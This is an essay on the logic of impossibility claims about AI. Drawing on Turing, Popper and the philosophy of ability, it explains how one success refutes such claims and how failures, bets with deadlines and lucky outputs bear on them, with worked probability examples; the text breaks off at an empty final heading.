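# Why impossibility claims about AI can be refuted but never confirmed

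## What an impossibility claim says and why evidence bears on it one way

An impossibility claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that no machine, or no machine of some kind, can do a given task. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything". In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a lecture that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused. A possibility claim is the opposite statement, that some machine can or will do the task. One working machine can refute an impossibility claim and confirm, or show to be true, the opposing possibility claim. No number of failures can do the reverse, because a machine that nobody has built yet might succeed.

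Both remarks reached a wide audience through the British mathematician Alan Turing, who wanted to answer them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think and worked through nine objections. Some objectors grant that machines can do everything described so far but add that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing listed sixteen values of X, including character traits such as kindness, initiative and a sense of humour, and abilities such as learning from experience or using words properly. The list also includes falling in love, making mistakes, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing "something really new".

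Turing noted that people seldom offered any support for these statements, and he guessed that they came from experience with existing machines. A man sees thousands of machines in his life. They are ugly, each has one narrow use, and each becomes useless when the job changes slightly. He concludes, mostly without noticing, that all machines must be like that. Turing called this "scientific induction", meaning reasoning from observed cases to a general rule, and he thought the sample was far too small. He remarked that most English children could conclude by the same method that the whole world speaks English and that French is a waste of time. He also argued that many of the limits people had seen came from a lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare, so the man in the example was generalising from machines with almost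 no memory to machines with any amount of it.

Lovelace's remark is easier to defend. Turing quoted the physicist Douglas Hartree, who pointed out that it did not rule out future electronic equipment that could "think for itself". The machines built or planned in her day did not seem to have that property. On this reading, she was describing what she knew of one design, whereas the claim "You will never be able to make one" covers every design that anyone will ever have.

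### The claim written with quantifiers

Logicians make the reach of a claim explicit with quantifiers, the words "every" and "some" (in symbols, ∀ and ∃). Let D(m, t) stand for "machine m does X at time t", and let ¬ stand for "not". The impossibility claim then becomes:

∀m ∀t ¬D(m, t)

The claim that AI cannot do X means that no machine, including those nobody has built, will do X at any time in the future. This claim is open-ended because it has no limit on time or on which machines it covers. A claim limited to named systems, a test procedure or a deadline is bounded.

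To deny the claim, one puts "not" in front of it and moves the "not" inward. Each time it passes a quantifier, "every" turns into "some":

¬∀m ∀t ¬D(m, t)
∃m ¬∀t ¬D(m, t)
∃m ∃t ¬¬D(m, t)
∃m ∃t D(m, t)

The two negations in the third line cancel, and the last line means that some machine does X at some time. *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?*, a logic text from the University of Texas at Austin, uses the same step in an example about birds. "Not all birds can fly" becomes "some bird cannot fly", and one baby emu is enough to prove it.

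The formula is a little weaker than what Turing's opponents had in mind, because it has "does not" where they said "cannot". Popper illustrated the difference in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) with the moa, an extinct giant bird of New Zealand. He supposed that a moa could live sixty years or more in good conditions, but that a virus in New Zealand killed every one before fifty, and that moas never lived anywhere else in the universe. Then "all moas die before the age of fifty" would be true of all places and times, but only by accident, because a moa could have lived longer. Likewise, it might be true that no machine ever does X only because nobody bothers to make one that does. Turing came close to giving an example when he wrote that somebody could perhaps make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt to do so "would be idiotic".

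### The argument, one step at a time

With the claim in this form, the argument for the asymmetry needs four premises.

1. If no machine can do X, then no machine ever does X.
2. A report that a particular machine did X at a particular time, once people accept it, contradicts "no machine ever does X".
3. Any finite set of reports that particular machines failed at particular times is consistent with a success by some other machine, or by one of the same machines later.
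4. Reports of that kind, and only finitely many of them, are all that observers ever have.

The first two together mean that one accepted success refutes the impossibility claim. The last two together mean that observation never confirms it.

Few people would dispute premise 1, since whatever happens is possible. Adding premise 2 gives an inference that logicians call modus tollens: if A then B; not B; therefore not A. Popper held that this is the only strictly deductive way to reach a conclusion about a universal statement from particular facts, and that the conclusion is always that the statement is false.

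Turing quickly refuted one claim on his list, that machines cannot make mistakes. He set mechanical faults aside and pointed out that a machine could still reach a false conclusion, since it might do nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly. Such a machine would be useless, but the claim covers all machines, so one is enough to refute it. Another claim on the list, that machines cannot learn from experience, took longer to refute, but learning from experience is now the ordinary way to build AI systems.

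Premise 3 holds because, for any list of failures, however long, we can describe without contradiction a world in which every failure on the list happened exactly as reported and the next machine does X. If the list entailed that no machine ever does X, that description would contain a contradiction.

Turing used the same reasoning against a different objection, which holds that people are not machines because no complete set of rules covers human behaviour. He agreed that nobody can write down rules of conduct for every situation, but he distinguished these from laws of behaviour, meaning laws of nature that apply to a human body. He knew of no circumstances in which anyone could say of those, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." As an example, he described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure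 number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a new number. An investigator could fail to do so for years even though the program was following a rule.

Premise 4 is about observers, not logic. Machines differ from moas here because people can build one on purpose to overturn a claim. Popper wrote that the way to test a conjecture that certain events are impossible is to try to bring them about. With machines, this is ordinary engineering, so the supply of possible counterexamples keeps growing.

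Suppose, contrary to premise 4, that somebody watched every machine until the end of time and saw none of them do X. This would confirm that no machine ever does X, but not that no machine can, as the moa example shows. Popper argued that to establish that something is physically impossible, one would have to search the whole world and every other world with the same laws but different starting conditions. An impossibility claim therefore can't be confirmed, both because we can't watch every machine and because doing so still wouldn't be enough. But a single machine doing X would refute both "never does" and "cannot".

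### Popper on laws, prohibitions and symmetry

Some of the best-established statements in physics can also be refuted but never confirmed. In section 15 of his book, Popper rewrote laws of nature as denials. The conservation of energy becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine", and the law of elementary charge becomes the statement that no electrical charge exists other than a multiple of the elementary one. He compared laws in this form to prohibitions, because they rule things out. A scientist who accepts one report of something a law rules out, such as a perpetual motion machine in a particular place, has to give up the law. In this form, the conservation of energy is itself a claim about machines, and "No machine puts out more energy than it takes in" has the same logical form as "no machine has a sense of humour".

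Popper called statements like these strictly universal, and statements of the form "there is a such-and-such" strictly existential. He described both as "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can decide each in only one direction. A single case confirms the existential statement and refutes the universal one. Failing to find a case settles neither, because nobody can search all of space and time.

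Logic does not favor people who believe in machines. Popper wrote that the logical relations themselves are symmetrical. Possibility claims are the mirror image of impossibility claims, since observation can confirm an open-ended possibility claim but never refute it. An asymmetry appears only once science has chosen to test its statements against reports of particular things at particular places and times. Such reports can only refute universal statements and only confirm existential ones.

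Popper did not regard immunity from refutation as a strength. Someone who claims that a machine will one day be kind can fairly answer every failure with "not yet." He classed bare existential statements like this as non-empirical because no observation could contradict them, and he counted universal prohibitions as scientific because an observation could. By that standard, the people Turing was answering had made the more scientific claim, even though their grounds for it were very weak.

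A possibility claim can take on some of the same risk if it says more than that something exists. Popper's example is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The periodic system implied that it existed, but every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory, so that searchers knew what to look for. The claim "some machine will do X" excludes nothing, but "a machine of this design, with this much storage, will do X" excludes a good deal, because someone may build that machine and find that it does not work.

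### Confirming and supporting

Confirming a claim here means showing that it is true, and supporting it means giving some weaker reason to believe it. Many philosophers use "confirm" for the weaker relation. The four premises concern only confirming in the stronger sense. They leave open whether observation can support an impossibility claim, for example whether a thousand honest failures make a later success less likely.

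According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper denied that evidence can ever give grounds for thinking a theory true, or even likely to be true. Hales (2005), in *You Can Prove a Negative*, argued that induction is meant to make conclusions probable, not certain, and that people who reject it for lacking certainty lose their grounds for expecting water from the kitchen tap. The asymmetry holds whichever of them is right. Failed attempts support an impossibility claim without confirming it if Hales is right, and do neither if Popper is right, but a single success refutes the claim in both cases.

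How much a failed search supports an impossibility claim depends on whether the search would have found the thing if it existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of a camp. A camper who sees no grizzly bear there has good evidence that there is none, but one who sees no small bugs has learned very little about whether there are any. Turing criticized his contemporaries on similar grounds for judging what machines can do from the machines they had seen. Suppose a machine needs a large memory to be kind. Then those thousands of machines, which had small memories, would all have lacked kindness whether or not a machine can be kind, and looking at a thousand more like them would have added almost no evidence.

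That complaint applies only to some impossibility claims, whereas the logical point applies to every open-ended one. Crease (2007), in *No-way physics*, recalls that the mathematician Edmund Whittaker called principles such as the ban on perpetual motion "postulates of impotence". Whittaker described each as a conviction that nobody will ever manage some particular thing, whatever method they try. He held that no finite number of experiments directly produces such a conviction, yet he thought all of thermodynamics could be regarded as a set of deductions from two of them. Strictly speaking, then, observation has confirmed the ban on perpetual motion no more than the ban on funny machines. But the first has a working science built on it, while the second had almost nothing, and treating them alike because neither is certain ignores most of what there is to know about them. Bayesian probability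 theory offers a way to quantify such differences.

### Why the saying about negatives is wrong

Some negatives can be proved, so the saying that one cannot prove a negative, which people often use to summarize the asymmetry, is false as it stands. For example, anyone can prove that there is no elephant in a room by looking around it. Grayling (2008), in *Grayling's question*, gave the example of showing that a piggy-bank has no pennies in it. Bertrand Russell once asked the young Ludwig Wittgenstein to admit that there was no rhinoceros in the room, and looked under all the desks without finding one, but Wittgenstein refused. Smith and Heck (2009), two philosophers answering a reader's question about the saying, dismissed Wittgenstein's position.

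Part of the trouble is that "prove" has two meanings. In mathematics and logic, a proof derives its conclusion from premises by fixed rules, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. Elsewhere, as Grayling explained, people call evidence proof when it makes rejecting the conclusion irrational. Hardly any statement about the world, positive or negative, can be proved by the stricter standard, but the claim about the elephant is easy to prove by the looser one.

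Proving that there is no elephant in a room is easy because the room is small enough to search completely and an elephant is too big to miss. If the claim were about a flea, looking round the room would prove very little. The Texas text gives the example of a negative that almost certainly nobody will ever prove, that there is no life except on Earth, because the search would have to cover the universe. An open-ended claim about machines is even harder to prove in one respect, since many of the machines it covers do not exist yet and even a complete search of the present universe would not find them.

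Impossibility claims are hard to prove because they cover every member of a class that nobody can check completely. Their negative wording has very little to do with it. Pogge (2012) compared "there are no black swans" with "all elks like mushrooms". The second sentence contains no negation but is just as hard to prove, because one would have to check every elk that has ever lived or ever will, while a single elk that dislikes mushrooms would disprove it.

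Popper made the same distinction, separating strictly universal statements from ones that are only "numerically universal", such as the statement that no human being now living on Earth is taller than eight feet. The class of living people is finite, so given enough time somebody could check each person, and Popper counted the statement as a set of claims about particular individuals. Many statements about AI are also numerically universal. "None of these five programs solved this problem in Tuesday's test" is a negative statement that whoever ran the test can confirm from the results, but those results cannot confirm that no program will ever solve the problem.

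### Three assumptions

The argument holds only if the claim is open-ended. If the claim has a deadline or is limited to a list of named systems, the search can end, and the claim becomes more like the one about the elephant.

Refuting an impossibility claim also assumes that people can recognise a success. Turing answered the claim that a machine can never take anyone by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him. He thought his critic would probably reply that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and was no credit to the machine. Popper required an effect that others could reproduce, not just a stray report, before he would count a law as falsified.

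Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that observation is the only evidence. Mathematicians can prove negative claims about infinitely many cases without checking each one, as in the schoolroom proof that there is no largest prime number, which Smith and George (2011) mention. Turing cited a similar result about computers, that any such machine, even one with unlimited storage, will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all.

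## Which machines, which task and by when

Someone who says "AI cannot diagnose patients" may mean that no machine ever will, as the wording suggests, or only that a chatbot misread a rash last week. The sentence doesn't specify which systems it covers, what counts as diagnosing, what help and computing power the system may have, how often it must be right, or by what date. How the speaker fills those gaps determines whether observation could ever confirm the claim.

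### What the sentence leaves open

"AI" may mean one model, such as OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini. It may mean every model of one type, such as large language models, which developers train to predict text. Or it may mean any computer at all.

Even a model's name leaves unclear which system a speaker means. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the trained model from the product that a company builds around it. The product adds instructions, filters, search and other tools, and it can carry out the model's requests and return the results to it. Products built on the same model can therefore behave very differently, and Lin recommends specifying these additions when describing what a system can do. Lin's examples include a warning from the publisher SAGE that some models may have incomplete knowledge because their training data stop at a particular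 year. Whether that matters for a given question depends on whether the product can look things up.

The task also needs to be specified precisely. Diagnosing a disease from a doctor's written summary is a different task from questioning a patient and choosing which tests to order. Lin quotes a policy, shared by SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which describes language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This is an impossibility claim in official use, but it comes with no test that an editor could use to check it. Lin would ask which concrete tasks the publishers mean and how reliably a particular system does them under documented conditions.

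People more easily overlook how much help a system gets, how reliable it must be and what period the claim covers. A system might have ten seconds of computing or ten hours, and a doctor might or might not correct its first answer. The system might have to be right once, which luck could explain, or nineteen times in twenty. The present tense of "cannot" also leaves the period unclear, because the word can be taken to mean "cannot yet" or "never will".

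### Six readings of one claim

Suppose a hospital has a test of 200 written cases, and a system passes if it names the right disease in at least 160 of them. The table keeps this test fixed and varies the rest of the claim.

| Reading | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, with one fixed prompt and no tools, failed the test on 3 March 2026. | A score of 160 or more in that sitting | A score below 160 in that sitting |
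| GPT-4o mini cannot pass the test, whatever prompt and tools it has. | One pass, with any prompt and any tools | No number of failures, since an untried prompt or tool might work |
| No system on public sale on 3 March 2026 passes the test under one fixed procedure. | A pass by any of those systems under that procedure | A failure by every one of those systems under that procedure |
| No machine will pass the test by the end of 2029. | One pass by then | The end of 2029, if no machine has passed |
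| No large language model will ever pass the test. | One pass by a large language model at any time; a pass by another kind of machine would not count | No observation |
| No machine will ever pass the test, with any tools or any amount of computing. | One pass by any machine at any time | No observation |

Observation can confirm the claims about a single sitting, the systems on sale on one day, and the years up to 2029, because each covers a finite number of things to check. Popper called such claims numerically universal statements, like the one about the height of everybody now living.

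Naming a model, such as GPT-4o mini, does not by itself make an impossibility claim confirmable, because there is no end to the prompts and tools that somebody could give it. How hard testers look for good ones affects how strongly their failures support the claim. If the tools may include a second, stronger model, the claim is hardly about GPT-4o mini any more.

A deadline limits the number of machines as well as the time, because people will have built only finitely many by any given date. Confirming the claim still requires knowing what those machines did. A company could have a system that passes and tell nobody, and people outside the company would then wrongly believe at the end of 2029 that the claim had held. The usual remedy is to count only passes in official test sessions.

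The readings also differ in strength. Let M be the set of machines that a claim covers, d its deadline, and D(m, t) the statement that machine m passes at time t. A bounded claim then has the form:

∀m ∈ M ∀t ≤ d ¬D(m, t)

Adding machines to M or moving d later makes the claim stronger. The stronger claim is false whenever the weaker one is, but it may also be false when the weaker one is true. Suppose GPT-4o mini was on public sale on 3 March 2026 and the fixed procedure was one prompt and no tools. A pass that day would have refuted all six claims in the table, while a failure would have confirmed only one and left the other five open.

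Raising the pass mark, by contrast, makes an impossibility claim weaker and therefore safer, although it may sound bolder. "No machine will get all 200 cases right" is a weaker claim than "no machine will get at least 160 right", because a machine that got 170 right would refute only the second.

### What researchers test and what they write

Researchers who study AI in medicine, law or teaching test particular models on particular days, but many then state their conclusions about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how common this is. The two researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and found 112,303 candidate records. They kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported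 a numerical result. They used a DeepSeek language model to sort the records and read the abstracts, and coded a sample by hand as a check.

To measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available, they used research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the best model publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate one. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same year, are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six included the best model then available. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication.

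The size of that gap depends heavily on a guess about dates. Of the 4,757 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 877 gave the date of the test. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median to 14.84, and assuming a full year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was only 3.52. It seems safe to conclude that researchers usually test a weaker model than the best one available, but much less safe to say they are a whole generation behind.

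The papers omit the model's settings as often as they omit dates. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, and the user can often switch this on or off. Of 524 full papers on such models, 111 stated which setting the researchers had used, as did 23 of 1,044 abstracts.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI as a class rather than about the models tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). This estimate corrects the language model's labels for the errors that hand coding revealed. A direct count of the 231 hand-coded abstracts gave 53.2%. The odds that an abstract is worded this way rose by about 23% a year.

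They describe an invented but typical case. A team tests GPT-4o mini on clinical cases with a bare prompt, no extended reasoning, no tools and no web search, and it does badly. The abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a newspaper turns this into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who sees the headline concludes that language models cannot diagnose. Everyone has behaved reasonably, but the doctor now believes something close to the last claim in the table, when the team confirmed only something like the first.

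General wording does less harm when the result is a success, because one model that diagnoses well makes "AI can diagnose" true of some AI. The 52.5% figure covers abstracts reporting successes as well as failures, so it is not the share of papers that overstate a failure.

The audit also doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a finding isn't false just because the model tested was behind the frontier, and they did not rerun any of the studies with a newer one. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the best, as one might expect if old models were causing the negative results. Those papers tested models 0.29 points closer to the best, with a confidence interval that included zero. A stronger model might well have failed the same tests, but a reader usually can't tell from the abstract which systems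 failed, with what help, or when.

### Two bets with a deadline

Sceptics sometimes specify all of this, usually when money is involved. In 2002 the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges exchange typed messages with people and with a computer and try to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

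Turing had left many details of his test open, and Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules that fill them in. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews in all. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

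The rules cover any nonbiological machine, including one that simulates neurons, however much computing it uses. The human participants must have no technological or genetic enhancements by the standards of 2001. "By 2029" means by the end of that year. Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules do not set the number the computer has to pass. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, will write the detailed procedure.

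The bet depends on official sessions, so nobody has to know what every machine in the world has done. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for an early session by finding the money for it, and a final session is due in 2029. If no computer has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins.

The rules already mattered once, in 2014, when there were reports that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had passed a different and easier test. Kurzweil, who stood to gain from a pass, posted a transcript and judged the program inadequate. He said he expected a long period of doubtful claims. As of December 2026, the bet is still open with three years to run, and apparently no official session has been held.

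A newer bet, between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will be settled sooner. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks, and the two men bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage bet $20,000 that it would, against $2,000 from Marcus. At those odds, Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even on average. Both men have promised to give their money to charity whatever happens, so the winner only gets to choose the charity.

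Some of the tasks are things that ordinary adults do, such as following the plot of a new film or novel, or learning a new video game within hours. Others call for professional skill:

- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- writing short biographies and obituaries without making anything up
- producing more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain description

The hardest tasks in the bet include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with "little or no human involvement". Another of the hardest is turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that software can check, and a later clarification set the standard for this at 20 successes in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend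 on robots.

Marcus's side of the bet is an unusual impossibility claim because it requires AI to fail at only three of the ten tasks. He wins if AI does everything on the list except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries.

The bet also differs from Kapor's in what the judges have to decide. Kapor claims that no machine *will have passed*, which anyone can check against the record of the sessions. Marcus and Brundage wanted to know what is technically feasible, so a task may count as done even if nobody has built a system for it. They suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task as a guide to reasonable cost. Popper used the moas to show that "never does" is weaker than "cannot", and this bet is about "cannot". Reaching the deadline will therefore not be enough to settle it. Judges whom both men accept will have to estimate what people could have built,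 which may take months.

By September 2026, AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks, according to Marcus (2026) in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. A day later, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. However, Marcus is one of the two parties, and only the judges' opinion counts.

His count also came before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it in November 2026, and that the communities around the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that it took months of expert human guidance. If that is right,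 the proof fails the bet's condition of little or no human involvement. Without that condition, the judges would have had a much harder case to decide.

### What a passed deadline confirms

If Kapor wins, that will confirm only that no machine passed this test by the end of 2029. A computer could still pass under the same rules on 2 January 2030, which would refute the claim that no machine ever will pass but leave Kapor's win intact. The formula gives the same answer, since a claim about every time up to d doesn't cover the times after it.

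If Kurzweil wins, he refutes both the claim that no machine will pass by the deadline and the claim that none ever will. If Kapor wins, a machine could still pass later, so the bet can settle the argument over "never" only in Kurzweil's favour. Kapor was still reasonable to agree, because anyone who wants to collect on an impossibility claim within a lifetime has to bet on a weaker version of it. Others have made the same compromise, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who attaches dates to his predictions.

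The result of the ten-task bet will be even weaker evidence about what AI can never do, and it could mislead in either direction. Marcus could win even if AI had done seven of the tasks and so refuted seven open-ended impossibility claims, while a win for Brundage could leave the claims about two tasks unrefuted.

A missed deadline has the same limited effect on people who predict success. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it, and an investor named Damion Hankejh offered to raise the sum to ten million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not respond. Marcus counts the forecast as failed, though no agreed rules set when it would officially fail.

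In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus complains that this is the old forecast with the date quietly moved. That is a fair criticism of Musk's record, and the wording has changed a little too. But the new forecast is a separate claim, so the failure of the old one does not refute it. The new forecast has the same deadline as Marcus's bet with Brundage.

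## What a success must be like to refute the claim

The argument for the asymmetry assumes that if no machine can do X, then no machine ever does X. This is true when "can" means only "it is possible that". But in everyday English "can" often means having an ability, and the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that people sometimes do things they are not able to do. If the same is true of machines, one machine that does X may not be enough to refute the claim that no machine can.

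### Doing it once and being able to do it

Kenny concluded that one performance is not normally enough to establish an ability. Mandelkern (2024) quotes his examples in *Week 1*, a handout for a seminar on ability. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny could not remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed and got it right half the time. Pope Pius XII, who could not speak English in the normal sense, used to address American servicemen in English by memorizing speeches that somebody else had written. Kenny made an exception for tasks too difficult to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

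Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, starts from two observations that favour the opposite view, that success does entail ability. When a terrible darts player hits the bullseye by a fluke, it seems right to conclude afterwards that the player was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say beforehand, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." If "can't" rules out "will", then anyone who does hit the bullseye must have been able to.

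Boylan nevertheless thinks that success does not strictly entail ability. The counterexample is another player, who never misses the board but often hits the bottom half when aiming for the top, and vice versa. Before the throw, the player knows that the dart will land in one half or the other. If doing something entailed being able to do it, the player could therefore either hit the top half or hit the bottom half. But neither ability seems to belong to someone with so little control. Boylan then divides the board into a million numbered regions. The dart is certain to land in one of them, so by the same reasoning there would be a particular tiny region that this poor player can hit.

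Boylan's solution depends on time. What people are able to do depends on what will happen if they act in certain ways. Before the throw, nothing has settled where the dart will land, so it is not yet true that the player can hit the top half. Once the dart has landed there, the player can fairly say, "I was able to hit it."

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the simpler view that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it. The example is Susie, a child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Mandelkern thinks the chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock is obviously 0.1%, the same as the chance that she will hit it. If being able to hit it required control, which Susie plainly lacks, the chance that she will be able to would be zero. The evidence is Mandelkern's own intuition and some informal polling, which gives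 readers who think the chance is zero little reason to change their minds.

Boylan and Mandelkern disagree about the ability to make a particular throw, which philosophers call a specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she has no racquet or ball. There is hardly any dispute about general abilities. Mandelkern thinks everyone will agree that doing something once does not show that one can do it in general. People who say that AI cannot diagnose patients or write legal briefs usually have a general ability in mind.

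### What it means for a model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this literature to AI. Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried".

A success must be reliable to rule out luck. A hypothetical program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token (a word or part of a word) at random. It has some chance of producing any text a language model could produce, including a correct answer to any question, but it would be silly to credit it with knowing medicine.

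The condition about trying is there because even reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has memorised their labels. He can recognise these vases, which is a different ability from detecting forgeries. Real models have done much the same. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early Google language model that scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of that score came from rules of thumb, such as checking whether the two sentences shared words, and BERT did worse on examples where the rules gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

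A model "tries" to do X, in their sense, when doing X is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the model wants or intends anything. They test for this by changing the input. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the user had first told it to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, which would show that the model was not adding.

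Put together, the definition runs as follows:

A model can do X if and only if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that test X whenever it "tries" to do X.

"Conditions" covers the prompt, how software splits text into tokens, and the settings for choosing the next token. Because the definition requires success only under *some* conditions, a failure under one prompt doesn't show that the capability is missing. Testers following Harding and Sharadin's procedure run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs on which the model was not "trying", and count how many of the rest are right. The model has the capability if any set of conditions gives reliable success, but if none does, an untried set still might, as with the prompts for GPT-4o mini.

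Harding and Sharadin admit that their test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the sentence changes the right answer, so a tester can alter little without changing the task. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping.

### Which readings a single success refutes

The claim "no machine will ever produce this result" is false as soon as a machine produces it, even by luck or from memory. If either Boylan or Mandelkern is right, that success also makes "no machine was able to do it on that occasion" false. Refuting "no machine can do this reliably" takes many successes, and refuting "no machine can work this out" takes successes on questions that the machine cannot have seen, since it could have answered others from memory.

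UNIFORM, a program that picks words at random, might write a good sonnet. The same is true of nearly any text that machines are said to be unable to write, so sceptics who say that machines cannot write a good sonnet must mean something other than that it is strictly impossible.

If UNIFORM has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular text of 100 tokens is about 1 in 10^470. Many different texts may count as a success, but a single long and exact one, such as a correct fifty-page proof, is still enough to rule out luck, whereas a correct answer to a yes-or-no question could easily be a lucky guess.

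### Luck in numbers

Many tasks fall between these extremes, and for them the number of tries matters. Let p be the chance of success on one try, and suppose that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k tries = p^k

For Susie, p = 0.001. Over 1,000 throws, her chance of at least one bullseye is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The same calculation applies to 1,000 weak programs that get one try each. At least one of them is more likely than not to succeed, and anyone who sees only that success can't tell whether it came from luck or skill.

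The second formula is much stricter, because a system that succeeds nine times in ten will complete ten tasks in a row only 35% of the time.

| Chance of success on one try | At least one success in 10 tries | Success in all 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | practically never |
| 10% | 65% | practically never |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically always | 35% |
| 99% | practically always | 90% |

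AI researchers often report the chance of at least one success in k tries, which they call pass@k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a single problem and then averages over all the problems in a test. The order matters because models with the same average on one try can differ over several. A model with a 50% chance on every problem will solve nearly all of them in ten tries each. One that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest also averages 50% on one try, but extra tries won't raise its score.

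The fair score depends mostly on whether someone can easily pick out the successes. A mathematician who can check proofs can discard 999 bad ones and keep the good one, so one success in 1,000 may be enough. A hospital can't try 1,000 treatments on a patient and keep the one that works, so it would want to know how often the system gets every patient in a series right. Harding and Sharadin note that people may worry if a model can produce harmful outputs, such as hate speech, in any situation at all.

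The same multiplication lowers success rates on long tasks. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model has a 30% chance of getting each of five steps right, so it gets the whole problem right 0.3^5 of the time, or about 0.24%. Raising the chance for each step to 70% raises the chance for the whole problem to about 17%. They count a problem as beyond a model if its chance of success is below about 2.3%, and as reliably solvable if the chance is at least 12.5%, at which eight tries produce one success on average. The model therefore "cannot" solve the 0.24% problem, yet in 128 tries, the number they suggest, it has about a 27% chance of solving it at least once. With a threshold like this, a model can solve a problem even when the claim that it "cannot" is true.

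Successes can be very strong evidence against a claim about reliability without contradicting it. Suppose someone says that no machine gets more than half of a certain kind of case right, and a machine then gets ten out of ten. A machine that was right half the time would do that on average once in 1,024 runs of ten cases. Keeping the claim after that would be stubborn but not contradictory, whereas a single correct answer would contradict the claim that no machine ever gets a case right.

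### When a report of success is sound

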